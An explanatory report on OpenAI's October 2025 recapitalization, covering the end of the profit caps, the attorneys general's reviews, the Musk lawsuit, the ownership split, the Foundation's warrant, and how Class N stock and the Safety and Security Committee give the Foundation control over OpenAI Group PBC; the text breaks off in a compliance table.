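# OpenAI's October 2025 recapitalization: ownership, the Foundation's warrant and control of OpenAI Group PBC

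## What the recapitalization replaced and what it created

OpenAI, the California company behind ChatGPT, finished reorganizing on October 28, 2025. It now consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which began in 2015 as OpenAI, Inc., and a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells AI models. Both have the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors and held about 26% of its shares at closing. Investors and employees exchanged their limited claims on profits for ordinary shares, which rise and fall with the value of the company. OpenAI's chair announced this exchange, the recapitalization, on October 28 (Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*).

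### The capped-profit structure

OpenAI started as a research laboratory with no products, funded by donations. It raised $137 million in cash, plus computing credits from cloud companies, according to *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024). By 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, far more than donors would give, so its board created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit that could take investors' money. This arm was at first called OpenAI LP.

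Investors and employees could earn returns from this arm only up to a cap, and everything above it belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) set the cap for first-round investors at 100 times their investment in the announcement *OpenAI LP*. In an example TechCrunch gave at the time, a $10 million investment would reach its cap only after generating $1 billion. If it generated $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would receive the last $500 million.

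OpenAI negotiated a separate profit cap with each investor and expected the multiples to fall in later rounds, but it did not publish the later figures. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. According to the post, OpenAI never acknowledged this change. At 20% a year, a cap would grow about sixfold in ten years, so the nonprofit's claim on profits above it may have been worth much less than the original terms suggest.

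The 2019 structure also put the mission above profit. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the for-profit's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of principles, came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. The nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit, and only directors without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

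OpenAI's lawyers explained in a letter to California's Attorney General, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that the nonprofit had transferred assets to the for-profit in 2019 in return for a capped stake, on top of its right to the profits above everyone's caps. These two interests made up most of the nonprofit's charitable assets. In the recapitalization, it exchanged them for shares and a warrant.

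### The 2024 plan and its reversal

OpenAI first proposed a quite different structure. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* recounts that news broke in September 2024 that its chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to remove control from the nonprofit's board. OpenAI published the plan on December 27. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares at a valuation determined by independent advisers, hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care and education. It would have been very rich but had no special say over the company. Critics of the restructuring concluded in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the plan left the nonprofit only the powers of a minority shareholder.

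On April 9, 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's Attorney General to protect the nonprofit's assets. On May 5, OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control. In *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and "constructive dialogue" with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware's officials were blunter, saying OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" from the two attorneys general.

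The recapitalization still removed the profit caps. Altman told employees that the capped-profit structure had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies". He seems to mean that a cap matters when a single firm might capture an enormous share of the world's income, but mostly handicaps the firm that has one when there are several strong rivals. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a cap that investors never expect to reach doesn't reduce their expected returns. Their wish to remove it implies either that they gave real weight to returns above it or that they disliked the complexity. OpenAI has stressed the complexity, while Not For Private Gain stresses what the public lost, since the caps had been OpenAI's promise that outsized profits from AGI would go to humanity.

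### What a public benefit corporation is

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its founding document (Delaware Code, section 362, 2024). Section 365 requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit that the company has named. For OpenAI Group, that benefit is the mission.

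Directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider other people's interests only to the extent that doing so benefits stockholders financially, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). A conventional board that wanted to delay a profitable product because it might hurt the public would have to argue that the delay would eventually benefit shareholders, whereas a PBC's board can cite the harm itself. In the ruling Cooley discusses, the court extended this freedom to the sale of a company. It held that a PBC's directors are not subject to the Revlon duties, which require a conventional board selling control to seek the best price for stockholders.

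Little compels directors to use this freedom. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* points out that the board decides how to weigh the interests. Under Section 365, directors also owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit, so a member of the public who believes that OpenAI Group has neglected humanity has no claim against its directors on that ground. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a PBC as "required to advance its stated mission", which is stronger than a duty to balance interests. The mission came first under the 2019 agreements but is one of three considerations in PBC law. Any priority it still has at OpenAI Group comes from the Foundation's control and from a rule the attorneys general secured, which requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues.

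### Why OpenAI wanted ordinary shares

OpenAI recapitalized mainly to raise money. In December 2024 it wrote that investors wanted to back it but, at the scale it now needed, required "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In the May 2025 letter, its lawyers wrote that many potential investors in recent rounds had declined because of the structure, and that the investments OpenAI did secure were conditional on changing it soon. They contrasted this with the spending rivals planned for that year, up to $65 billion by Meta and $75 billion by Google. The letter is advocacy, addressed to a regulator whom OpenAI needed to persuade, but later events are consistent with it. Two months after the recapitalization closed, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank finalized a $41 billion investment, according to The Fletcher School.

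Separately negotiated caps also meant that two people who had invested the same amount could have different limits on their returns, which made stakes hard to price and sell. The lawyers' letter described the same problem with staff: OpenAI could not offer them "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests" while competitors were offering them lucrative packages. All holders now own stock with the same economic rights, but only the Foundation has special voting rights.

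Interchangeable shares are also the kind that stock exchanges trade. On the day the recapitalization closed, Altman said that OpenAI would probably have to go public to raise the money it needed, Transformer reported. By May 2026 the company was valued at $852 billion and remained on track for a listing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

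### Why two attorneys general had a say

State officials reviewed how OpenAI divided its shares, which they do not ordinarily do for a private company, because a charity that controlled the company would trade away its main assets.

OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware nonprofit, and under Delaware law the Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". People who could not sue OpenAI Group's directors as beneficiaries of a PBC therefore had a representative, Attorney General Kathy Jennings, as beneficiaries of the nonprofit.

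California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act gives the state's Attorney General primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charitable assets. The Act also covers nonprofits formed elsewhere that do business or hold assets in California, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). In their May letter, OpenAI's lawyers had declined to argue about the scope of that authority, on the ground that talks with both offices were going well. Federal tax-exempt status was a separate matter for the Internal Revenue Service.

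Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, in response to the news reports and more than two months before OpenAI published its plan. Her office hired independent counsel and the investment bank Moelis & Company as financial adviser, and coordinated with California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta. The review focused on whether the safety mission would come first, whether the nonprofit would control the new company, and whether the nonprofit was being treated fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. Fairness was the hardest to judge because the nonprofit was giving up a right to above-cap profits that could prove worthless or extremely valuable.

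In September 2025, OpenAI's chair said that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*). OpenAI gave California notice of the transaction on October 10 and 13. The reviews ended with the California memorandum, dated October 27, and Delaware's Statement of No Objection, which Jennings announced on October 28.

Neither document is an endorsement. Bonta agreed not to object, relying on what OpenAI had told his office, including its representation that the deal was fair or reasonable to the nonprofit from a financial point of view. His agreement was conditional on OpenAI having omitted no material facts, on no material change in its business making that information out of date, and on approval by the nonprofit's board. The memorandum reserves all his rights. Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but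 ending the agreement requires the other side's written consent.

Delaware Attorney General Jennings made her statement conditional on a list of commitments about control and safety. In her release, Jennings said she was pleased with the commitments and had decided not to object. This is weaker than the Fletcher School's description, which is that she "endorsed" the structure described in the California memorandum. An official who has only declined to object can more easily go to court later if something goes wrong. Not For Private Gain quotes Jennings as saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". Not For Private Gain itself called the result "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

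### Musk v. Altman

The main legal challenge came from Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the nonprofit's board in 2018. He had given it about $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). That was a little over a quarter of the cash it raised from donors. He sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business, and that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, had aided and abetted them.

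Musk had also asked California for relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf, but Bonta's office refused in the spring of 2025. The California memorandum did not end Musk's own suit, because its terms exclude any effect on other litigation. The day after the recapitalization closed, his lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said that the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal" (Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025)).

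At trial in a federal court in Oakland, California, Musk asked the court to undo the reorganization and remove Altman and Brockman. He also sought an order for OpenAI and Microsoft to give up as much as $180 billion in gains, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The trial lasted about three weeks. On May 18, 2026, a nine-member advisory jury decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The time limit was three years, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Because Musk sued in 2024, the decision means that the three-year period had begun by 2021 at the latest.

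The jurors therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose or whether the October 2025 exchange was fair. They also did not reach the claim against Microsoft or OpenAI's defense that Musk had acted with "unclean hands" by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026)). It is unconfirmed whether he filed the appeal, and no outlet appears to have reported a ruling on one by early December 2026.

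The structure stands, and a court is now very unlikely to unwind it at Musk's request. He would first have to overturn the jury's finding on the timing of his claims. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that this would be difficult, because the question was factual and a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer, Fortune reported. He would then have to win on the merits and persuade a judge to reverse a completed share exchange in a company that has since taken in tens of billions of dollars from new investors. The attorneys general are in a stronger position than Musk. The verdict concerned only the timing of his claims, and if OpenAI turned out to have withheld material facts from Bonta's office, a condition of Bonta's agreement not to object would have failed.

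## The equity split and the Foundation's warrant

The exchange, which the attorneys general did not block, gave the Foundation 26% of OpenAI Group and Microsoft roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. At that price, Microsoft's shares were worth about $135 billion and everyone else's about $235 billion.

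OpenAI has not published how the 47% is split between staff and investors. Transformer reported at the time that Sam Altman took no shares in the new company, and he still held none in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026).

### Microsoft's terms

The American Bazaar reported that Microsoft held about 32.5% before the recapitalization, counting its profit-sharing interest as shares. That figure excludes OpenAI's most recent funding rounds, so part of the drop to 27% came from dilution by other investors rather than from Microsoft's concessions in the negotiations.

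Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including models that reach AGI, a status an independent panel must verify. In return, it gave up its exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and the deal lifted long-standing restrictions on how OpenAI could raise capital (Fortune (2025)).

At the start of April 2026, Microsoft still had exclusive rights over OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, and Microsoft's Azure cloud still hosted OpenAI's own products, according to Particle.news' *Leak of OpenAI Cap Table Highlights Microsoft's Big Stake*. Amazon had just become the only outside cloud provider for Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI agents in businesses. A change to the Microsoft agreement in April allowed OpenAI to work with Amazon's cloud, though OpenAI has committed to buying a further $250 billion of Azure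 services (CentrumXP's *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*).

Besides its shares in OpenAI, Microsoft earns revenue from commercial agreements with the company. CentrumXP's summary of Microsoft's report for its 2026 fiscal year puts this revenue at $24.1 billion, made up of Azure sales and a share of OpenAI's revenue. By then, Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised to invest. Microsoft collects the revenue from these agreements whether or not OpenAI makes a profit, whereas the Foundation depends on the value of its shares.

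### Dilution and the 2026 funding round

When a company issues new shares, a shareholder who keeps the same number of shares owns a smaller percentage of the company. Suppose OpenAI Group has 100 shares, the Foundation owns 26 of them, and new investors buy enough new shares to own 10% of the enlarged company. There are now about 111 shares, and the Foundation's 26 make up 23.4% of them (26% × 0.9).

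The Foundation doesn't lose money in this example if the new investors pay a fair price. They would pay about $55.6 billion for a tenth of a company worth $500 billion before the investment and $555.6 billion after it. The Foundation's 23.4% would still be worth $130 billion. Dilution does reduce its share of later gains, so it would gain less than if the company had grown equally fast without new money. Dilution doesn't affect the Foundation's power to appoint directors, which comes from a separate class of stock.

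The largest dilution so far came in early 2026. OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, and Amazon promised $50 billion of that while Nvidia and SoftBank promised $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). The company was valued at $730 billion before the new money (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Funding on Track to Top $100 Billion in Latest Round* (2026)). Investors in the round were therefore buying 14.3% of the enlarged company.

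OpenAI does not appear to have published the Foundation's percentage since closing, but the available figures narrow it to about 21% to 23%:

- If the Foundation held 26% just before the round, it would hold 22.3% once OpenAI had issued all the new shares.
- When it announced the first part of the round in February, OpenAI wrote in *Scaling AI for everyone* that the Foundation's stake was now worth "over $180 billion". That is at least 21.1% of $852 billion.
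- Amazon owes $35 billion of its $50 billion only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone, reportedly AGI. Without the shares for that $35 billion, the Foundation's 22.3% would be 23.2%.

The Foundation's percentage could also have fallen slightly if OpenAI issued more shares to employees or if the Foundation sold some of its own. The Decoder reported that the Foundation might sell several billion dollars' worth of shares in the round to limit the dilution of other shareholders. A sale of that size would reduce its stake by less than one percentage point. The value of the stake has risen since closing, from $130 billion to more than $180 billion.

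A more precise table of OpenAI's owners spread online in April 2026, but it is probably wrong. It lists Microsoft at 26.79%, the Foundation at 25.8%, SoftBank at 11.66%, Amazon at 4.66% and Nvidia at 3.47%, according to Longport's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Structure*, which calls it a "suspected" leak. Particle.news describes it as a reconstruction. The table includes the new investors but leaves Microsoft's and the Foundation's stakes almost unchanged since closing, although a 14.3% share issue should have reduced each by three to four percentage points. Amazon's listed stake would also be worth about $40 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which matches neither the $50 billion Amazon promised nor the $15 billion it owed unconditionally.

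According to CentrumXP's summary, Microsoft's annual report still gives its stake as 27%, worth $135 billion. Both numbers probably date from the closing, since $135 billion is 27% of the October 2025 valuation.

A stock market listing would settle the question, because companies that go public have to disclose their largest shareholders. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that OpenAI submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026, but the submission was confidential and OpenAI had not decided on timing.

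### How the warrant works

On top of its shares, the Foundation holds a warrant, a contractual right to receive more shares later. OpenAI has published its main terms but not the document itself. It works as follows:

1. The parties fix a price per share in advance. OpenAI describes the milestone as a share price that has grown more than tenfold.
2. Nothing happens for 15 years, which puts the test in October 2040 if the period began at closing. The warrant doesn't dilute other shareholders in the meantime.
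3. At the end of the 15 years, the actual share price is compared with the fixed price. If it is no higher, the Foundation receives nothing.
4. If it is higher, the Foundation receives shares, and the further the price exceeds the fixed level, the more shares it receives.

Because the test comes at expiration, a share price that reached twelve times its starting level in 2035 and fell back to nine times by 2040 would apparently earn the Foundation nothing. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 16.6% a year. The early 2026 round valued the existing shares at $730 billion, up to 46% above their value when the recapitalization closed, but the price still has to rise almost sevenfold from there.

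The milestone is a tenfold rise in OpenAI Group's share price, and each new share the company issues raises the valuation needed to reach it. With no new shares, the required valuation would be $5 trillion, ten times the $500 billion at closing. The early 2026 round alone increases the number of shares by about 17% once all the shares are issued, which raises the required valuation to about $5.8 trillion. If the number of shares instead grew by 3% a year for 15 years, the required valuation would be $7.8 trillion. In that case, a company worth $5 trillion in 2040 would have a share price only 6.4 times the original, and the warrant would expire worthless.

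This makes the warrant harder to earn at a company that needs as much outside capital as OpenAI does. It also protects the other shareholders, because OpenAI Group can't trigger the payout just by raising money and becoming larger.

### What the warrant is worth

The first official valuation of the warrant appears to be in the Foundation's 2025 tax filing, which The New York Times obtained and reported on December 1, 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) excerpts the Times article. On December 31, 2025, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI Group equity and "rights to about $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares". The $167 billion total made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. It had begun 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

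The "rights" are almost certainly the warrant. According to the Times, OpenAI's 26% figure does not include them, and OpenAI describes the warrant as an addition to the 26%. A Chinese report on the same filing, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), describes the holdings as equity and warrants. If the rights are the warrant, the $26.8 billion is an estimate of the present value of an uncertain payout in 2040, not the value of shares the Foundation is owed today, as the Times's wording could suggest. About a sixth of the Foundation's reported wealth could then end up worthless.

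OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, which was one of the early complaints about it. A rough estimate is possible from the $26.8 billion using the Black-Scholes formula, a standard method for pricing such rights. Its inputs include the exercise price, the time remaining, an interest rate and the share price's volatility, a measure of how much it fluctuates. If the Foundation may buy shares at ten times the closing price, interest rates are 4%, and annual volatility is between 40% and 60%, the right to buy one share is worth between about 21% and 51% of a share's current price. The $26.8 billion would then correspond to a warrant over very roughly 10% to 25% of the shares that existed at closing.

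The table below uses both sizes and assumes that the Foundation keeps all its original shares and takes its gain on the warrant in shares instead of paying cash to exercise it. The warrant columns are illustrations, not disclosed terms.

| Share price after 15 years, relative to closing | Value of original shares | Warrant payout if it covers 10% of closing shares | Warrant payout if it covers 25% |
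|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | $1.3 trillion | $0 | $0 |
| 12 times | $1.56 trillion | $0.1 trillion | $0.25 trillion |
| 20 times | $2.6 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| 40 times | $5.2 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $3.75 trillion |

The payout is zero at the threshold and becomes large only well above it. OpenAI writes that the shares and warrant together position the Foundation to be "the single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. At closing Microsoft owned slightly more of the company, so the claim depends on the warrant paying out or Microsoft selling shares.

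### Was the nonprofit paid fairly?

The nonprofit gave up a right to all profits above the investors' caps. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thinks it received far too little in return. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, he argued that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion and received about a quarter of the company. An earlier post of his, which Transformer summarized, put the nonprofit's fair share at more than 50%. He reasoned that the nonprofit was selling its claim to the profits if AGI goes well and OpenAI becomes worth trillions.

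A simple model shows where he and OpenAI disagree. Let V be the company's eventual value and C the most that all holders of capped interests could receive in total. Under the old structure, the nonprofit got whatever was left after the caps, V − C, or nothing if V was below C. Under the new one, it gets 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when V − C = 0.26V, so V = C/0.74. If C is $1 trillion, the break-even value is about $1.35 trillion.

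| Eventual value of the company (V) | Old claim, with C = $1 trillion | New 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit gained from the exchange if OpenAI becomes only a very large company, but gave up most of its claim if OpenAI becomes larger than any company today. A fair price depends on how likely each outcome is, and even a small chance of the second matters a great deal. Suppose OpenAI will end up worth either $0.5 trillion or $10 trillion. With C at $1 trillion, the old claim has a higher expected value than what the nonprofit received for it if the chance of the $10 trillion outcome exceeds about 2%. Someone who takes OpenAI's account of AGI seriously would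 put the chance well above that.

The result depends heavily on C, which is unknown because OpenAI never published most of the caps. If C were $500 billion, the break-even value would be $676 billion, below the company's valuation in early 2026. With the reported 20% annual rise in the caps, a C of $1 trillion would grow to about $6.2 trillion after ten years, and the break-even value would be $8.4 trillion, which would weaken Mowshowitz's case.

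The model also leaves out the nonprofit's capped stake, which would have paid it something even when V was below C. It ignores dilution, which reduces the 26% over time, although new investors under the old structure would have added their own capped claims to C. It also omits the warrant, OpenAI's main answer to the charge that 26% was too little. Under the assumptions used above, with no other new shares, the warrant would raise the Foundation's total at a $10 trillion valuation from $2.6 trillion to between about $2.9 trillion and $3.3 trillion. That is a real improvement but still far below the old claim's $9 trillion. The gap would close only if the warrant were much larger than the filing seems to imply, or if C were much higher than $1 trillion.

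OpenAI's supporters can reply that the company's value, V, would not have been the same under both structures, because investors were unwilling to keep financing a company with capped returns, and that a smaller share of a more valuable company may be worth more. This is a serious point, but if the fair share was 50%, the recapitalization would have had to make the company about 1.9 times as valuable for a 26% stake to match it. The value of the existing shares rose by at most 46% between closing and the early 2026 round, and some of that rise would presumably have happened anyway. However, the $500 billion starting point may already have reflected investors' expectation that the caps would be removed. Mowshowitz himself conceded that the Foundation's 26% would be worth "substantially more" than $130 billion if the deal went through.

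Timing also favors the deal. Taylor emphasized that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Its old claim would have paid out only after investors had reached their caps, perhaps decades later or never, and money to prepare society for AGI is of little use if it comes after AGI does. The new wealth is easier to use, but the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* points out that much of it exists on paper. To spend it, the Foundation has to sell shares, borrow against them or receive dividends, and selling early means giving up later growth.

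OpenAI also points to the process. The nonprofit's board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously, and an investment bank separately advised Delaware's Attorney General. This makes a careless or obviously one-sided price less likely, but it doesn't show how the board's advisers valued the profits above the caps. Neither their analyses nor the probabilities they assigned to the largest outcomes appear to be public.

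## How the Foundation controls OpenAI Group

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group because it alone holds the Class N stock, a special class of shares that carries the right to appoint the company's directors. Its 26% stake would not give it control of an ordinary company, where the other shareholders could outvote it on every question. The Foundation's ordinary shares determine how much money it makes. If it sells some of them, or new investors dilute them, it keeps the Class N stock and its powers.

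### What the Class N stock does

Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, only the Foundation's board can appoint OpenAI Group's directors as long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock. The Foundation's board can also remove directors, and OpenAI says it can do so at any time. Not For Private Gain, citing the company's certificate of incorporation, writes that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote. The other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board this way in any 12 months.

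The other shareholders would find it hard to remove a director. If each ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation now holds about 22% of them, holders of roughly 85% of the remaining shares would have to agree to reach two-thirds, which is impossible without Microsoft. Shareholders could remove a director they considered too devoted to the mission, but the Foundation would choose the replacement. Removal becomes easier as the Foundation's stake is diluted. At closing, it would have required 90% of the other shares.

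OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to do any of six things:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- change the article of its certificate that states the mission
- sell material assets or agree to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a contractual term that normally covers mergers and sales of the company
- issue more Class N stock
- create or issue other stock that can vote on the election of directors, except for certain Class B shares, such as those it issues in acquisitions
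- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder

This list omits most business decisions, including raising money, setting prices, signing computing contracts and lobbying. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit had what Not For Private Gain calls "management-level control" of the for-profit. The nonprofit now influences these decisions mainly by choosing the people who make them.

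The Foundation's board also appears to have lost its direct power to fire the chief executive. Previously, a simple majority of the board could fire Sam Altman, and it did so in November 2023, though he returned within days. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 instead require a vote by two-thirds of OpenAI Group's nonemployee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), which relays an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. The company had eight such directors after July 2026, so firing Altman would take six votes and three directors could block it. A majority of the Foundation's board could overcome their opposition by replacing OpenAI Group's directors, but that would be much more drastic.

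The Foundation's board can also give up the Class N stock, which would end the Foundation's appointment and approval powers. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to a charter amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights. This requirement would probably cover a surrender of the stock, although it does not mention one. The directors also owe legal duties to the mission and to the public, so an attorney general could challenge a surrender that served neither.

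### The safety rule

OpenAI Group's directors balance the mission against other interests on most questions, but they may consider only the mission on safety and security. Not For Private Gain regards this rule as the most important concession the attorneys general won. OpenAI had to write the rule into the company's certificate because a PBC's directors have no primary duty to its mission by default, as Not For Private Gain pointed out in May 2025.

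Suppose OpenAI Group has finished a new model, but tests leave some doubt about whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and delaying its release by a month would cost $1 billion in revenue. The directors of another PBC could weigh the lost revenue against the risk, but OpenAI Group's directors are not allowed to count it as a loss to shareholders, including the Foundation.

A director could still defend a commercial choice by saying that the billion would pay for research that benefits humanity, or that a delay would hand the lead to a less careful rival. The rule does not exclude these arguments because both are about the mission. The OpenAI Charter weighs against them, since it commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI Group must publish the Charter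 as the principles it will use to carry out the mission, but the commitment to stop competing is not in the certificate, and Not For Private Gain concludes that it does not legally bind the company.

The rule's scope depends on what counts as a safety or security issue, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation of that phrase. The rule covers everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) decides. It clearly covers a decision to release a model, but it might not cover lobbying against a safety law, where commercial interests and the mission could easily conflict.

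### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the SSC in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). The committee's present authority comes from a board resolution of September 15, 2024, which OpenAI has not published. The SSC oversees how OpenAI handles safety and security when it develops and deploys models. It can require mitigations, up to halting a release, even for a model that falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

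The SSC is a Foundation committee, so it would not ordinarily have authority over another corporation's staff. The memorandum therefore requires a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. California receives a copy of the contract and any material amendment. The Foundation must also notify the state in advance of material changes to the committee's authority.

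The SSC's chair may not be a director of OpenAI Group. Zico Kolter, who OpenAI says directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, has been chair since before the recapitalization. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as a non-voting observer. He receives the information directors regularly get, plus anything else they are given on AI safety and security. The SSC can halt a release without the company board's agreement.

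### What the two states can check

The 21-day notice requirement also covers changes to OpenAI Group's mission and moves of either headquarters out of California. It gives California time to act but no veto, so an attorney general who objected would have to go to court. The period starts only once the notice contains all the material facts. The state can hire experts to review the transaction at the Foundation's expense.

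Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and senior OpenAI Group staff must be available to meet them every quarter. The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law does not require of PBCs. California can take disputes over any of these terms to the San Francisco court. Delaware obtained matching commitments on notice, meetings and reports.

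Other commitments concern how the two entities run themselves:

- OpenAI Group must have a majority of independent directors, and only independent directors may sit on its audit, compensation and nominating committees.
- Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties to each.
- OpenAI must keep working to reduce risks to teenagers and others.
- OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

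According to Not For Private Gain, the states' oversight may have become more active, even though the nonprofit they supervise controls less of the business. Officials could previously investigate a general breach of duty, but now they have specific promises to enforce and regular meetings where they can ask about them.

### Nearly identical boards

At closing, the Foundation had eight directors, and all except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The Foundation's board appoints and removes the company's directors, so seven of the eight people making those decisions were company directors themselves. OpenAI says it arranged the boards this way to "avoid fragmented governance" and to ensure that the mission and commercial success advance together.

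Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. Altman's brief dismissal in 2023 is some evidence that it tried. Not For Private Gain argues more carefully that if most directors feel loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's power to appoint and remove them mostly protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering such powers for the nonprofit as a defense against a hostile takeover.

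OpenAI's reply is partly persuasive, because two boards with different members could deadlock, and outside directors may know too little about a fast-moving company to supervise it. However, Kolter receives OpenAI Group's information as a board observer rather than a director, so the Foundation could keep its directors informed without putting most of them on OpenAI Group's board.

The overlap also makes business ties more important. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined both boards in July 2026. Both banks are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain (2026) counted six of the Foundation's ten directors at that point as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. For example, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and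 Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer.

The memorandum lets OpenAI Group's board decide whether such a relationship compromises a director's independence. Altman is the only employee among the nine directors, so if only employment disqualified a director, eight would be independent and the company would have its required majority. If commercial ties disqualified all six directors who have them, only three would be independent.

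### The record up to September 2026

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers rather than approving everything comes from Kolter's testimony in Musk v. Altman in May 2026. He said that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee's requests for more information had delayed releases many other times, and that the committee had met no pushback. But the public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted, or whether they came before or after the recapitalization.

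In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance with its commitments to the two states. The group, a critic of the restructuring, worked mostly from public information, so its "presumed" ratings generally mean it found no sign of a breach.

| Rating | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant (5) | California headquarters; Foundation control through Class N stock; identical missions; publication of the Charter; SSC power to halt releases |
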